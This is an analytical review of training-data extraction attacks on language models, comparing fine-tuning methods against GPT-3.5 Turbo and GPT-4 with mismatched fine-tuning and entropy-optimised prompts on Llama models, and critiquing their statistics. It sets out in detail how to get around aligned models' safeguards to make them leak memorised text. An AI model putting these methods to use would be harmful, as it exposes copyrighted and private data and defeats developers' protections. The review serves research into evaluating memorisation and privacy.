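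Suppose one of the 1,000 fine-tuning documents is a hotel's cancellation policy, and the fine-tuned model later reproduces 60 tokens of it. The policy is on the web, so the output matches the collection, but we can't tell from the output whether the model memorised the text in pretraining or picked it up in fine-tuning.

Nasr and colleagues therefore counted a 50-token sequence only if it appeared in the collection but not in the fine-tuning data. This is conservative because it also excludes any passage that the model had memorised in pretraining but that also appeared in the fine-tuning data.

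The researchers also checked how often the models repeated their fine-tuning data. After training on the memorised passages, GPT-3.5 Turbo produced no 50-token sequences from them. GPT-4 produced 94, out of 195,382 distinct sequences, and all 94 were meaningless lists of two-letter strings. The models trained on Pile documents repeated them very rarely.

The check looks for exact copies, so it could miss text that a model adapted from its fine-tuning data. For example, websites often use the same legal notice with a different company name. A model could learn the notice during fine-tuning, insert another company's name and match a different web page. But it would need to get every changed word right. That might happen when only one name differs, but it is not a plausible explanation for long matches in general.

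### Books and newspaper articles

Random snippets can show that a model has memorised something, but an author or a newspaper wants to know about a particular text. To check specific texts, the researchers changed the fine-tuning examples. The user's message became a longer opening of a document, from 20 characters to half its length, and the target was only the text that followed. They then prompted the model with the beginning of a test document and checked whether the next 50 tokens it generated matched the original exactly.

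The researchers first tested the fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo on passages from the repeated-word experiment that they had kept out of the fine-tuning data. The models completed over 75% of these. This confirms that the method can recover memorised text, but it is weak evidence about other documents, because the researchers had chosen only passages that GPT-3.5 Turbo had already emitted once.

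For excerpts from published books, the success rate was about 4% with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 6% with GPT-4. The prompts were long, averaging 315 tokens, or most of a printed page. However, the researchers did not know which of the books OpenAI had used in training. Any book it had not used counts as a failure, so the rate for books in the training data could be higher.

The newspaper test used articles from the *New York Times* lawsuit. Given only the headline and the first 400 characters, fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 reproduced parts of several articles. They were less successful with random *Times* articles from the same period. The researchers left fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo out of this comparison because a filter stopped its output after a few tokens when the output matched an article from the lawsuit.

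The random articles are a better guide to how much of the *Times* GPT-4 had memorised. The newspaper had good reason to build its case on articles that OpenAI's models could reproduce, so those articles were probably easier to extract than most. But the random articles are not a negative control, because OpenAI may have trained on them too.

In the dispute between the *Times* and OpenAI, the experiment supports the claim that GPT-4's weights contained the articles, because the prompt stopped at 400 characters and fine-tuning on 1,000 unrelated documents is very unlikely to have supplied the rest. It does not show that a reader could have got the articles out of ChatGPT in ordinary use. Retraining a model is a much bigger intervention than writing an unusual prompt, and Cooper, one of the paper's co-authors, points out that the fine-tuned model was no longer the one OpenAI had widely deployed.

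### OpenAI's response and later models

The researchers told OpenAI about the repeated-word problem on 30 August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. By the time of the 2025 paper, a patch had blocked that method. The paper reports no fix for fine-tuning, which its authors expected to be harder to prevent without significant changes to the service. It is easy to block requests to repeat a word forever, but a customer may have good reasons to want a model that continues text, such as drafting reports in a house style.

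*Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* distinguishes between a vulnerability, which is a flaw, and an exploit, which is one way of taking advantage of it. Blocking the repeated-word prompt removes an exploit but leaves the memorised text in the weights, where another method may reach it. Fine-tuning is one such method, and it also worked on GPT-4, where repeated words had failed.

The experiment gives good evidence that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, as they were in late 2023 and early 2024, had memorised far more than their ordinary replies revealed, but it does not show how much more. The same version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 4% or 17% depending on which 1,000 documents the researchers used for fine-tuning, and neither figure measures the share of the training data that it had memorised.

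The figures also do not apply to current models. Memorisation depends on how a developer trains a model, and in a separate experiment Nasr and colleagues extracted a larger share of the training data from models that had gone through the same data more times. They suspected that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT in this way but could not check, and later models may have been trained differently. Safeguards have also changed. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 eventually refused to continue in 2025 tests that used another method.

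## How mismatched fine-tuning works

Nasr and colleagues fine-tuned chat models directly on the task they wanted performed, continuing a document from its opening words. Ko and colleagues used no documents. They trained aligned models on ordinary questions, each paired with the answer to a different question, and then prompted the models with short strings of tokens chosen to keep the next-token predictions uncertain. They give separate explanations for why the training and the prompts help, and both go further than their evidence.

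### Building the mismatched pairs

The questions came from two public datasets. TruthfulQA contains questions that people often get wrong because of a common misconception, and WikiQA pairs search-engine questions with sentences from Wikipedia. Ko and colleagues removed repeated questions from WikiQA, keeping the first answer listed for each. Within each dataset, they shifted the answers at random, so most questions received an answer to a different question. They then combined the two datasets and dropped any pair with a question under 10 characters or an answer under 50, which left 1,998 pairs.

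These three invented pairs show what the result looks like:

| Question | Answer after the shift |
|---|---|
| How do bees find their way back to the hive? | A cantilever bridge is built from beams that are each supported at only one end. |
| What is a cantilever bridge? | Sourdough bread rises because wild yeast in the starter produces carbon dioxide. |
| Why does sourdough bread rise? | Honeybees find their way back to the hive by using the sun and familiar landmarks. |

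All three answers are true and well written, and each would be a good answer to one of the other questions.

It is unclear how many of the 1,998 pairs were mismatched. A random shuffle leaves only one answer in its original place on average, however large the dataset. But Ko and colleagues also describe their data as a mixture of truthful and deliberately incorrect pairs, without giving the proportions.

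They trained a rank-8 low-rank adapter on all of the model's linear layers for 100 iterations of 16 pairs each. The learning rate warmed up over the first tenth of training, about ten steps. Qi and colleagues found that a warm-up of that length prevented most of the damage that benign data did to refusals. If mismatched SFT weakens alignment despite this warm-up, abrupt early updates are probably not the main reason.

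Each training example was the question followed by the answer, with no chat template, a format closer to pretraining text than to a conversation. Ko and colleagues had two aims. One was to return the model to continuing text, and leaving out the template may contribute to that whether or not the answers fit the questions. The other was to create "internal representational confusion" by pairing questions with mismatched answers.

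### What the loss can teach

Mismatched SFT uses the ordinary SFT loss, so we can work out which predictions would minimise it. Let Q be a question drawn at random from a dataset and A its answer. Let p(a | q) be the true probability of answer a given question q, and r(a | q) the probability that the model assigns. The expected loss, in bits, is:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 r(A \mid Q)\right] = H(A \mid Q) + \mathbb{E}_Q\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid Q)\,\|\,r(\cdot \mid Q)\big)\right]$$

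H(A | Q) is the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the question is known. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the model's. It is never negative and is zero only when the two agree, so the lowest possible loss is H(A | Q).

Shuffling keeps the same questions and the same answers but breaks the link between them. If the new answer is independent of the question, its probability is p(a) whatever the question was. The best predictor then ignores the question and learns the overall distribution of answers. Its loss is H(A), the entropy of that distribution, so shuffling raises the lowest possible loss by:

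$$H(A) - H(A \mid Q) = I(Q; A)$$

The right-hand side is the mutual information between question and answer in the original data, or how many bits the question reveals about its answer.

Suppose there are only four possible answers, all equally common, and each question has exactly one right answer. On matched data, a perfect model gives the right answer a probability of 1, so its loss is 0 bits. On shuffled data, each answer follows a given question a quarter of the time. Shuffling has removed the 2 bits of information that the question gave about the answer, so the model can do no better than give each answer a probability of 1/4, for a loss of 2 bits.

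A model that keeps answering correctly does much worse. If it gives the right answer a probability of 0.97 and each of the other three 0.01, its average loss on the shuffled data is about 5 bits. Training on this data therefore pushes the model away from confident, relevant answers and towards giving all four the same probability. It puts almost no pressure on the model to avoid the right answer in particular, because ruling out one of 1,998 equally likely answers lowers the loss by less than a thousandth of a bit.

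With real sentences, most of this pressure should fall on the start of the answer. A question about bees makes a sentence about bridges very unlikely, but the model predicts each token from the earlier answer tokens as well as the question. Once the answer has begun "A cantilever bridge is built from", the model can predict the rest as it would any sentence about bridges, and the question hardly matters. The later tokens mostly train the model to continue encyclopaedic prose. If alignment mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply, as Qi and colleagues argue, mismatched answers put the most pressure on those same tokens.

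Ko and colleagues shifted the answers within each dataset, so the answers still depended partly on the questions. A question in the style of TruthfulQA, for example, still predicts an answer in that style. Knowing which of the two datasets an answer comes from gives at most one bit of information per answer.

A larger complication is that the pairs form a fixed list, and someone who memorised it could give the assigned wrong answer to every question. Picking one answer out of 1,998 takes about 11 bits per question, so the mismatched data contain something specific to learn. But no rule connects the questions with their assigned answers, such as bees with bridges, so a model could learn the pairings only by memorising them individually.

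### Did the models learn the wrong pairings?

Ko and colleagues believe that mismatched fine-tuning encourages the model to learn the incorrect pairings, at least to some extent. They write that this disturbs the model's established knowledge and creates conflicts in its internal representations.

The amount of training makes this doubtful. If an iteration is one optimiser step, 100 iterations with 16 pairs each cover 1,600 examples. The full dataset has 1,998 pairs, so in an ordinary pass the model would have trained on no pair more than once and would have missed about 400. If Ko and colleagues counted each small batch of two pairs as an iteration, the model trained on only 200 pairs. The argument fails only if "iteration" means a pass through the whole dataset, which would be unusual.

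Language models usually need more than one exposure to learn an arbitrary fact in fine-tuning. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on a mixture of facts that were familiar to it and facts that were new. After five to ten passes through the data, when its accuracy on held-out questions was highest, it had learned most of the familiar facts but only a small fraction of the new ones. By 50 passes it had learned them all. The new facts were at least true and sensible, whereas nothing in the model's earlier training supports a link between bees and cantilever bridges.

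Models also tend to learn the general distribution of a dataset before its particular contents. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models on invented biographies, each giving a person's birthplace, employer and so on. The models quickly learned how common each birthplace was. Their loss then stopped falling for a while at the entropy H(A) from the derivation above, which is the loss of a model that has learned the distribution but nothing about any individual. They learned who was born where only later, and this took longer when there were more people.

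*Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* (2024) describes a similar order for random strings. Models that see the same string repeatedly go through a "guessing phase", in which they have learned which tokens can appear but not where. In two of the models, uncertainty peaked at around the eighth pass, then fell to zero as they memorised the string. Random strings are harder to learn than English sentences, so uncertainty need not peak at the eighth pass on Ko and colleagues' data. But a single pass would probably still end during the earlier phase.

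Mismatched SFT could still disturb a model's knowledge without teaching it the wrong pairings. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their models on new people, recall of the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones. Their experiments suggest that the new data corrupted associations stored in the feed-forward layers, while the attention patterns used for recall stayed stable. Ko and colleagues propose a fairly similar mechanism.

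Gekhman and colleagues found less forgetting. After early stopping, a model they had fine-tuned only on unknown facts still correctly answered 95.6% of the questions in the best-known category. The figure fell to 55.8% only after 50 passes through the training data. Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned small models on synthetic biographies of unfamiliar people, whereas Gekhman and colleagues used PaLM 2-S, which is much more like the models Ko and colleagues used. The synthetic-biography results may therefore exaggerate how fragile a large model's knowledge is. However, neither experiment used plainly irrelevant answers, which may do more damage than unfamiliar facts.

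If the disturbance were severe, it would probably damage the memorised text too, since that text is stored in the same weights. The extraction test works only if long passages survive the fine-tuning intact.

A simpler explanation is that the model learned to ignore the request and write in the style of the answers, though this is an inference that Ko and colleagues did not test. Many of those answers are Wikipedia sentences. TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, so if each appeared once, at least 1,181 of the 1,998 pairs came from WikiQA. A model that responds to any input with confident encyclopaedic prose already behaves much like a base model, and Wikipedia is the kind of widely copied text that models memorise.

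*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest experimental support. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with answers from A to D. In one version of the data, the answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the four letters, and in another, half were B and half were C. On new unfamiliar questions, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over the four letters, while the second's approached an even split between B and C. Kang and colleagues call this a "blind guess" because it depends on the answers in the fine-tuning data rather than the question. On familiar questions, both models still favoured the right letter.

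In mismatched data, the best policy is to guess blindly on every question, familiar or not. But Kang and colleagues' models had learned to do this only on questions where they had no useful knowledge. Ko and colleagues' models could have answered many of their questions correctly, so to guess blindly they had to unlearn the habit of answering correctly within 100 training steps.

Models fine-tuned on mismatched pairs may not have completely unlearned the link between questions and answers. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned base models on 1,030 answers with the questions left blank. This could teach the models only what answers look like, yet they followed instructions quite well. The Llama-2-7B version won 43.3% of comparisons with a normally instruction-tuned model, while the untouched base model won 2.4%. The link between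 questions and answers came from pretraining, and learning the style of the answers did not remove it. Mismatched fine-tuning is harsher, because the question is present and the loss penalises the model for using it.

Hewitt and colleagues also devised a measurement that could help show what a model learns from mismatched SFT. They checked how often a model gives a question's real answer a higher probability than an answer to some other question. Llama-2-7B did so 80.4% of the time before instruction tuning and 77.4% afterwards, and a model that ignored the question would score about 50%. Researchers could run this check before and after mismatched SFT, on questions from the fine-tuning data and on new ones. If the model had learned to ignore questions, the score would fall towards 50% on both sets. If it had picked up only the register, the score would stay high on both. If it had learned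 the wrong pairings, it would give the assigned wrong answers higher probability than other wrong answers, but only for questions in the fine-tuning data. Ko and colleagues do not report such a test.

### Prompts that keep the model uncertain

The other half of the method concerns what the tester types in after the fine-tuning. Ko and colleagues look for prompts that make the model uncertain about the next token, and they measure this with token-level entropy:

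$$H_t = -\sum_{u \in V} p_{t,u}\,\log_2 p_{t,u}$$

V is the model's vocabulary, and p with subscripts t and u is the probability that token u comes at position t. If one token has probability 1, the entropy is 0 bits. If four tokens each have probability 1/4, it is 2 bits, and if 100 tokens each have probability 1/100, it is about 6.64 bits. The entropy should be close to zero after "once upon a", and it will be high after a string of unrelated words in several languages.

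The prompt is a snippet S made up of L tokens. Ko and colleagues try to make the model uncertain throughout the snippet, so they minimise the negative of the average entropy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CIA}}(S) = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} H_t$$

The method is called Confusion-Inducing Attacks (CIA). A gradient-guided search repeatedly replaces tokens in the snippet with others that raise the average. The search needs the model's weights but no training data, because it doesn't target a particular output.

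Here H_t is the entropy of the model's prediction just before it reads token t. The average therefore excludes the prediction for the first token that the model generates. The snippet's last token does not affect the average, because it can influence only later predictions.

Ko and colleagues also tried maximising only the entropy of the prediction that follows the whole snippet. If sustained uncertainty matters, this should work less well than the averaged version. It extracted fewer exact matches from two of the three base models but slightly more from Llama 1, at 16.4% of outputs against 16.0% for the averaged version. The averaged version looks like the better choice overall, but these results do not show that the uncertainty has to be sustained.

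Mismatched SFT may by itself raise entropy. In the example with four answers, a model trained on matched pairs has 0 bits of uncertainty about the answer, and one trained on shuffled pairs has 2 bits. A model that is "confused" in this sense is only spreading probability over more answers, which is the correct response to shuffled data and need not involve internal conflict. This extra uncertainty may not carry over to the optimised snippets, since they don't resemble questions.

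### Is high entropy necessary?

Ko and colleagues got the idea from the older method of asking a model to repeat a word forever. They gave Llama 2 (70B) 500 such prompts, and in 78% of cases it eventually stopped repeating the word. Most of what followed was meaningless. When the model did produce memorised text, they observed a run of high-entropy predictions just beforehand, as in an output that recites "The Lord is my shepherd".

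They accept that high entropy does not guarantee memorised text, but they call it a "necessary precursor" and write that its absence "appears to preclude" memorised output in this kind of extraction. That is a strong claim to draw from the repeated-word prompts, which in their main results produced an exact match in one of Llama 2's 500 outputs (0.2%). If the two sets of prompts were the same, the original pattern may come from a single case.

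Their numerical evidence comes from two other methods: prompting a model with random tokens, and re-running the earlier fine-tuning experiment with training on Pile documents and prompts from Wikipedia. They averaged the entropy over the five tokens just before the memorised text in outputs that contained it, and over the first five generated tokens in all other outputs.

| Method | Before memorised text | Start of other outputs |
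|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 6.64 bits | 6.10 bits |
| Fine-tuning on Pile documents, Wikipedia prompts | 7.21 bits | 3.81 bits |

With random tokens, the difference is small. An entropy of 6.64 bits is equivalent to an even choice among about 100 tokens, and 6.10 bits to an even choice among about 69. Uncertainty was high whether or not memorised text followed, so it would be a poor predictor of which outputs contain memorised text.

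The gap is much larger after fine-tuning, equivalent to about 148 tokens compared with 14. But the two groups differ in position as well as in memorisation. The first five tokens of an output continue a Wikipedia snippet, often by finishing a phrase, and there may be fairly few plausible options for them. Memorised text can begin much later, as Nasr and colleagues found with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The five tokens before a memorised passage also probably fall where one piece of text ends and another begins. Many things could come next there, so entropy might be just as high before a new passage that the model composes itself. A fairer comparison would measure both groups at the same position, or compare the starts of memorised passages with the starts of ordinary ones.

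The larger gap may also depend on very few outputs. In their main experiment, Ko and colleagues fine-tuned three aligned models on Pile documents and found exact matches in only 13 of 1,500 outputs. They do not say which outputs they used for the entropy comparison, how many there were or how much they varied. None of the entropy figures comes from a model after mismatched SFT, so they do not show that mismatched SFT works by raising entropy.

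Averages cannot show that high entropy must precede a memorised passage. If nine memorised passages each followed 8 bits of entropy and a tenth followed 1 bit, the average would be 7.3 bits, but the tenth would disprove the rule. Testing the rule requires the lowest values, and Ko and colleagues give only the means.

Models can produce memorised text without first becoming very uncertain if the prompt leads into it. Chen, Han and Miyao (2024), in *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models*, prompted the Pythia models with passages from their training data and measured entropy as the models continued them. Entropy dropped when a model began to reproduce memorised text and jumped when it began to write something else. It was also lower in the context before memorised tokens.

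This rules out high entropy as a general condition for reproducing memorised text. It does not directly contradict Ko and colleagues, whose claim is about prompts that contain no part of the passage. With those prompts, the model has to get from unrelated text to the start of a memorised passage, and it plausibly passes through a point where many continuations are possible. No published study seems to have tested this by repeating their comparison with matched positions.

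The better evidence for a link between entropy and extraction is that raising entropy on purpose seems to help. On all three base models, the snippets Ko and colleagues optimised for high entropy extracted more text than random ones. Entropy is therefore a useful search target, although optimised snippets may differ from random ones in other ways that matter, such as which tokens they contain.

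## What mismatched fine-tuning extracted, and what the ablation shows

After mismatched SFT, three aligned Llama models emitted more memorised text than under any other method Ko and colleagues tried. For two of the models, the increase is too large to be due to chance. It is much less clear whether the mismatched answers caused it, because Ko and colleagues compared mismatched answers with ordinary ones on only one model, and the comparison rests on fewer than twenty exact matches.

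### Counting the matches

Each model received 500 prompts per method. It always picked its most probable next token and wrote between 100 and 512 tokens. An output with at least one match counted once, so the results are shares of outputs. They are not comparable with the figures Nasr and colleagues reported for ChatGPT, which are shares of tokens.

To find matches, Ko and colleagues searched for pieces of each output with *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024), a search engine for exact phrases. It is built from suffix arrays, the kind of index that Nasr and colleagues used. It covers four public collections totalling five trillion tokens, and takes about 20 milliseconds to count a phrase in one of them, RedPajama, which has 1.4 trillion tokens. For every document that the search returned, Ko and colleagues found the longest stretch that it shared with the output. They then extended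 that stretch in both directions, allowing zero, five or ten differing tokens, and checked whether it reached 50 tokens.

Their filter against repetitive text is lenient, since a 50-token match passes with only five different tokens.

For each token in a set of human-written documents, Liu, Min and colleagues measured the longest run of immediately preceding tokens that also appeared in The Pile. The median was six tokens, far short of a 50-token match. Text that Llama 2 (70B) wrote by always picking its most probable token overlapped with The Pile more than human writing did, and adding randomness to the choice reduced the overlap. Ko and colleagues' rule for picking tokens therefore probably produces more matches than a chat service with some randomness would.

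They also do not report how many distinct passages they found. If ten different prompts led a model to recite the same psalm, that would count as ten successes.

### One output under three rules

In one published example, the output is a download page for an Android app. The closest training document is a page about a different app, apparently from the same website.

- Under VM@50, the match is a run of 51 identical words. It starts by saying that the app "is available for download from our website" and ends by recommending an antivirus scan.
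- Under M5@50, the match extends back to include the file size, which is 2.10 MB in the output and 7.55 MB in the document.
- Under M10@50, it also takes in the app's name and the date of its last update, both of which differ.

This output counts under all three rules because its identical part is long enough by itself. The looser rules matter for outputs whose longest identical stretch is too short. An example about the National Hockey League may be one such case, since the passage given as the VM@50 match is only 20 words long, or roughly 30 tokens. The label may mark only the identical part of a near match. But if the scoring program counted passages like this one as exact matches, the verbatim rates are too high.

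The app page is good evidence that a model memorised the website's standard wording, but not that it memorised anything about a particular app. In another example, a market-research summary, the output has "frozen yogurt" where the training document has truck trailers. Four of the seven examples read like Wikipedia articles, and one is a school principal's welcome letter. Ko and colleagues do not name the model that produced each example, so some or all of them may come from base models.

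Tolerating mismatches also makes coincidence more likely. Suppose a model has the same chance q of guessing each token of a text it was never trained on. The chance that it gets at most k of 50 tokens wrong is:

$$P(k) = \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{50}{i}(1-q)^{i}\,q^{50-i}$$

| Chance per token | No mismatches | Up to 5 | Up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1 in 475 million | 1 in 84,000 |
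| 0.8 | 1 in 70,000 | 1 in 21 | More than 1 in 2 |

These figures somewhat exaggerate the danger because they are calculated as if a model returned to the original wording straight after a mismatch. A real model that picks a different word often continues differently. Still, in very predictable prose, a near match is far weaker evidence of memorisation than an exact one.

Ko and colleagues defend the near matches by showing that they keep the original's meaning. With up to five mismatches, the similarity in meaning was between 96.4% and 99.7%. But a model that composed a standard notice from general knowledge would also produce text with nearly the same meaning.

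### Results for the three aligned models

Ko and colleagues mainly compare their method with the earlier fine-tuning method, for which they trained each model on Pile documents and prompted it with snippets of Wikipedia. For their own method, they used mismatched SFT and then prompted the model with snippets optimised for high entropy.

| Model | Fine-tuning | VM@50 | M5@50 | M10@50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
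| Llama 2-Chat (70B) | Pile documents | 1.4% | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| Llama 2-Chat (70B) | Mismatched | 3.0% | 5.4% | 8.6% |
| Llama 3-Instruct (70B) | Pile documents | 1.0% | 1.8% | 2.8% |
| Llama 3-Instruct (70B) | Mismatched | 6.0% | 17.2% | 18.8% |
| Llama 3.1-Instruct (8B) | Pile documents | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.1-Instruct (8B) | Mismatched | 2.8% | 10.2% | 10.6% |

The paper's introduction gives extraction rates of "up to" 18.8% and 10.6% for the two Llama 3 models. Those figures allow ten mismatches, and the verbatim rates are 6.0% and 2.8%. The preceding sentence in the introduction gives verbatim rates of 22.2% and 16.0% for two base models. A reader who compares the two sentences would conclude that mismatched SFT makes an aligned model leak almost as much as a base model.

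The Llama 2 models allow a fairer comparison, because Ko and colleagues tested both the base and the chat version with optimised snippets. The base model produced exact matches in 22.2% of outputs, and the chat model did so in 3.0% after mismatched SFT. Allowing up to ten mismatches raised the rates to 27.0% and 8.6%, which left most of the gap in place.

For Llama 3-Instruct, mismatched SFT produced 30 exact matches out of 500, compared with 5 using Pile documents. For Llama 3.1-Instruct, the counts were 14 and 1. If the two methods were equally good, gaps this large would arise less than once in a thousand experiments. For Llama 2-Chat, the counts were 15 and 7, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in twelve (p ≈ 0.08, two-proportion test).

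These results don't isolate the effect of mismatched answers, because the two methods use different prompts as well as different training data. The baseline is also the weaker of the two versions Nasr and colleagues tried. Their other version, which trained on passages ChatGPT had already emitted, worked twelve times as well on Llama 2-Chat. Ko and colleagues left it out because they wanted methods that need no known training data. That is reasonable, but it means their method is the best of those they compared rather than the best available.

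The gap between exact and near matches is also strangely large after mismatched SFT. For the base Llama 2 model, allowing ten mismatches raised the rate by about a fifth. After mismatched SFT, it roughly tripled the rate for Llama 2-Chat and Llama 3-Instruct and almost quadrupled it for Llama 3.1-Instruct. Fine-tuning may have disturbed the models' recall, causing them to reproduce passages with small errors. The models may also have learned other versions of the same web pages, or written predictable prose that came close to a real page by chance. Each explanation fits the published figures, but only the last would make the near matches false positives.

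### The ablation on Llama 2-Chat

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a method to see how much that part contributed. Ko and colleagues ran theirs on Llama 2-Chat (70B). The table gives their percentages as counts out of 500. The Wilson intervals show which underlying rates are compatible with each count.

| Fine-tuning | Prompts | Exact matches | 95% interval | Up to 5 mismatches | 95% interval |
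|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | 6 | 0.6–2.6% | 6 | 0.6–2.6% |
| None | Optimised | 6 | 0.6–2.6% | 9 | 0.9–3.4% |
| Benign | Optimised | 3.5 | 0.3–1.9% | 18 | 2.3–5.6% |
| Mismatched | Random | 12 | 1.4–4.1% | 27 | 3.7–7.7% |
| Mismatched | Optimised | 15 | 1.8–4.9% | 27 | 3.7–7.7% |

Mismatched SFT clearly increased extraction. Near matches rose from 6 to 27 with random prompts (p ≈ 0.0002) and from 9 to 27 with optimised prompts (p ≈ 0.002), and neither rise is plausibly due to chance. Exact matches also rose, from 6 to 12 with random prompts (p ≈ 0.15) and from 6 to 15 with optimised prompts (p ≈ 0.05), but these results are less conclusive.

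Ko and colleagues conclude that it is the mismatch that helps, because fine-tuning on benign data gave an exact-match rate of only 0.7%, compared with 3.0% for mismatched data. Taken at face value, that gap is unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.01). With up to five mismatches allowed, however, the rates were 3.6% for benign data and 5.4% for mismatched data, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in six (p ≈ 0.17). On this measure, benign fine-tuning accounts for half of the rise from 9 to 27 matches. The ablation doesn't report results for the ten-mismatch measure used for the headline rates.

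The 0.7% figure doesn't fit 500 outputs, because it would mean 3.5 matches. Every other figure in the ablation corresponds to a whole number. It may be a typing error for 0.6% or 0.8%, which would make little difference, but Ko and colleagues may also have used a different number of outputs for this condition. Both published figures, 0.7% and 3.6%, fit one and five matches in 140 outputs. In that case, the advantage of mismatched data on exact matches could easily be chance too (p ≈ 0.13). They fit seven and 36 matches in 1,000 outputs equally well, which would make the advantage much more secure. The strength of the paper's main evidence for mismatching therefore depends on the number of outputs behind these figures, which the paper does not report.

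The paper's tables contain at least one other error. In a comparison of two ways to optimise prompts for the base Llama 2 model, one method has a rate of 28.8% with up to five mismatches allowed and 22.6% with up to ten. The second rate cannot be lower than the first, because every output with at most five mismatches also has at most ten.

The intervals above reflect only chance variation in which 500 prompts the researchers used. They are too narrow if many outputs repeated the same passage. They also exclude differences between training runs, and a different shuffle of the answers might have given 10 exact matches, or 20. Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025) state in their *Responsible NLP Checklist* that they report point estimates without error bars or variance across random seeds.

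### Optimised and random prompts

The entropy search added little on Llama 2-Chat. After mismatched SFT, random prompts of 20 tokens produced 12 exact matches and optimised prompts produced 15, a difference well within chance (p ≈ 0.56). When up to five mismatches were allowed, each type of prompt produced 27 matches. Without fine-tuning, each produced 6 exact matches.

Optimised prompts raised the rate of exact matches on the base Llama 2 model from 10.8% to 22.2%, but this advantage nearly disappeared on the chat model. It is unclear why. Mismatched SFT may already have made the chat model so uncertain that raising its entropy further helped little. But optimised prompts did not help before the fine-tuning either, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

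The result is convenient for testers who don't have the model's weights, because an entropy search requires them and random prompts don't. Ko and colleagues suggest that such a tester could upload mismatched pairs to a provider's fine-tuning service and then prompt the model with random tokens. The ablation supports their choice of prompts, but they did not try the procedure on a commercial service.

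### What else the fine-tuning changed

The benign condition should use the same questions with their own answers, in the same format and for the same number of steps, to isolate the effect of mismatching. Ko and colleagues do not describe their benign data, so its source, its size and whether the training examples used a chat template are unknown. If the data were ordinary instructions in Llama 2's chat format, the two conditions differed in at least three ways, any of which could explain why fine-tuning on mismatched data extracted more exact matches.

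The missing chat template is a plausible explanation for the rise from 6 to 15 exact matches after fine-tuning. Ko and colleagues left the template out of both the mismatched training examples and the optimised prompts they gave to aligned models. The prompts presumably had the same raw form before and after fine-tuning, so they can't explain the rise. But 100 steps of training on raw text could by themselves teach a chat model to continue text when it sees no template, whatever answers the training examples contain.

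Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, show that the template alone changes what a model emits. Developers usually introduce the template's markers only after pretraining, so a model may come to associate them with the data used in that later training. The researchers tested this on OLMo 2 13B, an aligned model whose training data are public. They sampled 1,000 texts after the marker that begins a document, and another 1,000 after that marker plus the one that opens a user's turn. They then used embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers, to find the most similar example in the alignment data for each text. The average similarity was 0.857 without the user marker and 0.892 with it.

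The weights were the same in both runs, so the extra marker must have moved the outputs towards the alignment data. Omitting the template could plausibly move an aligned model the other way, towards pretraining text. But the experiment did not measure that directly, and the shift was small, so we cannot infer how much of the rise in extraction is due to the missing template.

Barbero and colleagues show that aligned models also memorise text from later training, which searches of public pretraining data would miss. In one output, OLMo 2 reproduced a multiple-choice maths question from its supervised fine-tuning data with the same answer but different wrong options. The two texts scored 0.699 on character-by-character similarity, below the usual threshold of 0.9, but 0.986 on embedding similarity. Barbero and colleagues estimate that string matching undercounts such extraction at least tenfold.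 They also recovered reinforcement-learning questions word for word from another model, Open-Reasoner-Zero. A tester who used their embedding measure would catch more copies but would find it harder to rule out coincidence, because they chose the embedding threshold of 0.95 by eye and two maths questions can be nearly identical in meaning without either being a copy.

Training on the Wikipedia sentences among the mismatched answers may also lead the model to write others that it has memorised. Ko and colleagues criticise the older Wikipedia prompts for favouring public content over private information, but their own fine-tuning data may have the same bias.

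The count could also include text from the fine-tuning data, since the collections that Infini-gram searches include Wikipedia. Nasr and colleagues excluded any match that also appeared in their fine-tuning data, but Ko and colleagues do not describe such a step. This is probably a small problem, because the training was short and most single sentences contain fewer than 50 tokens. Searching the outputs for the 1,998 answers would be an easy way to check.

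### Whether the matched text was in the training data

Ko and colleagues could not check the matches against the Llama models' own training data, which Meta has not published. They relied on public collections such as RedPajama, whose makers designed it to resemble the data for the first Llama models. The Llama 3 models are newer, so the collections probably miss much of what they memorised. According to infini-gram's *API Endpoint* page, its searches also find only phrases that start and end at token boundaries, so they can miss a phrase that begins mid-token. Both problems make the extraction rates too low.

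OLMo 7B is the only model in the study with published training data, and Ko and colleagues tested only its base version. Infini-gram now offers training-data indexes of about 4.6 trillion tokens each for two aligned OLMo 2 models. Running mismatched SFT on either model and searching its index would show whether the matched passages were in its training data.

Ko and colleagues did not run a negative control, which would address the opposite error of counting text that the model never memorised. They could have used the same three rules to search the same outputs for matches with web pages written after the models' training ended. These matches may contain old boilerplate that the new pages repeat, and their number would show how often the rules pick out standard wording that no longer identifies a source.

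The effect of deleting a passage from the training data depends on whether partial copies are deleted too. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters from scratch and collected 50-token passages whose second half a model could complete from the first. They deleted every exact copy of those passages from the training data and trained new models on the rest. The new models still completed about 40% of the passages. In many cases near-duplicates or shorter fragments had survived the deletion, and in others the text was easy to predict, such as a sequence of numbers. When the researchers also deleted text that partly overlapped with the passages, the models could complete only about 1% of them.

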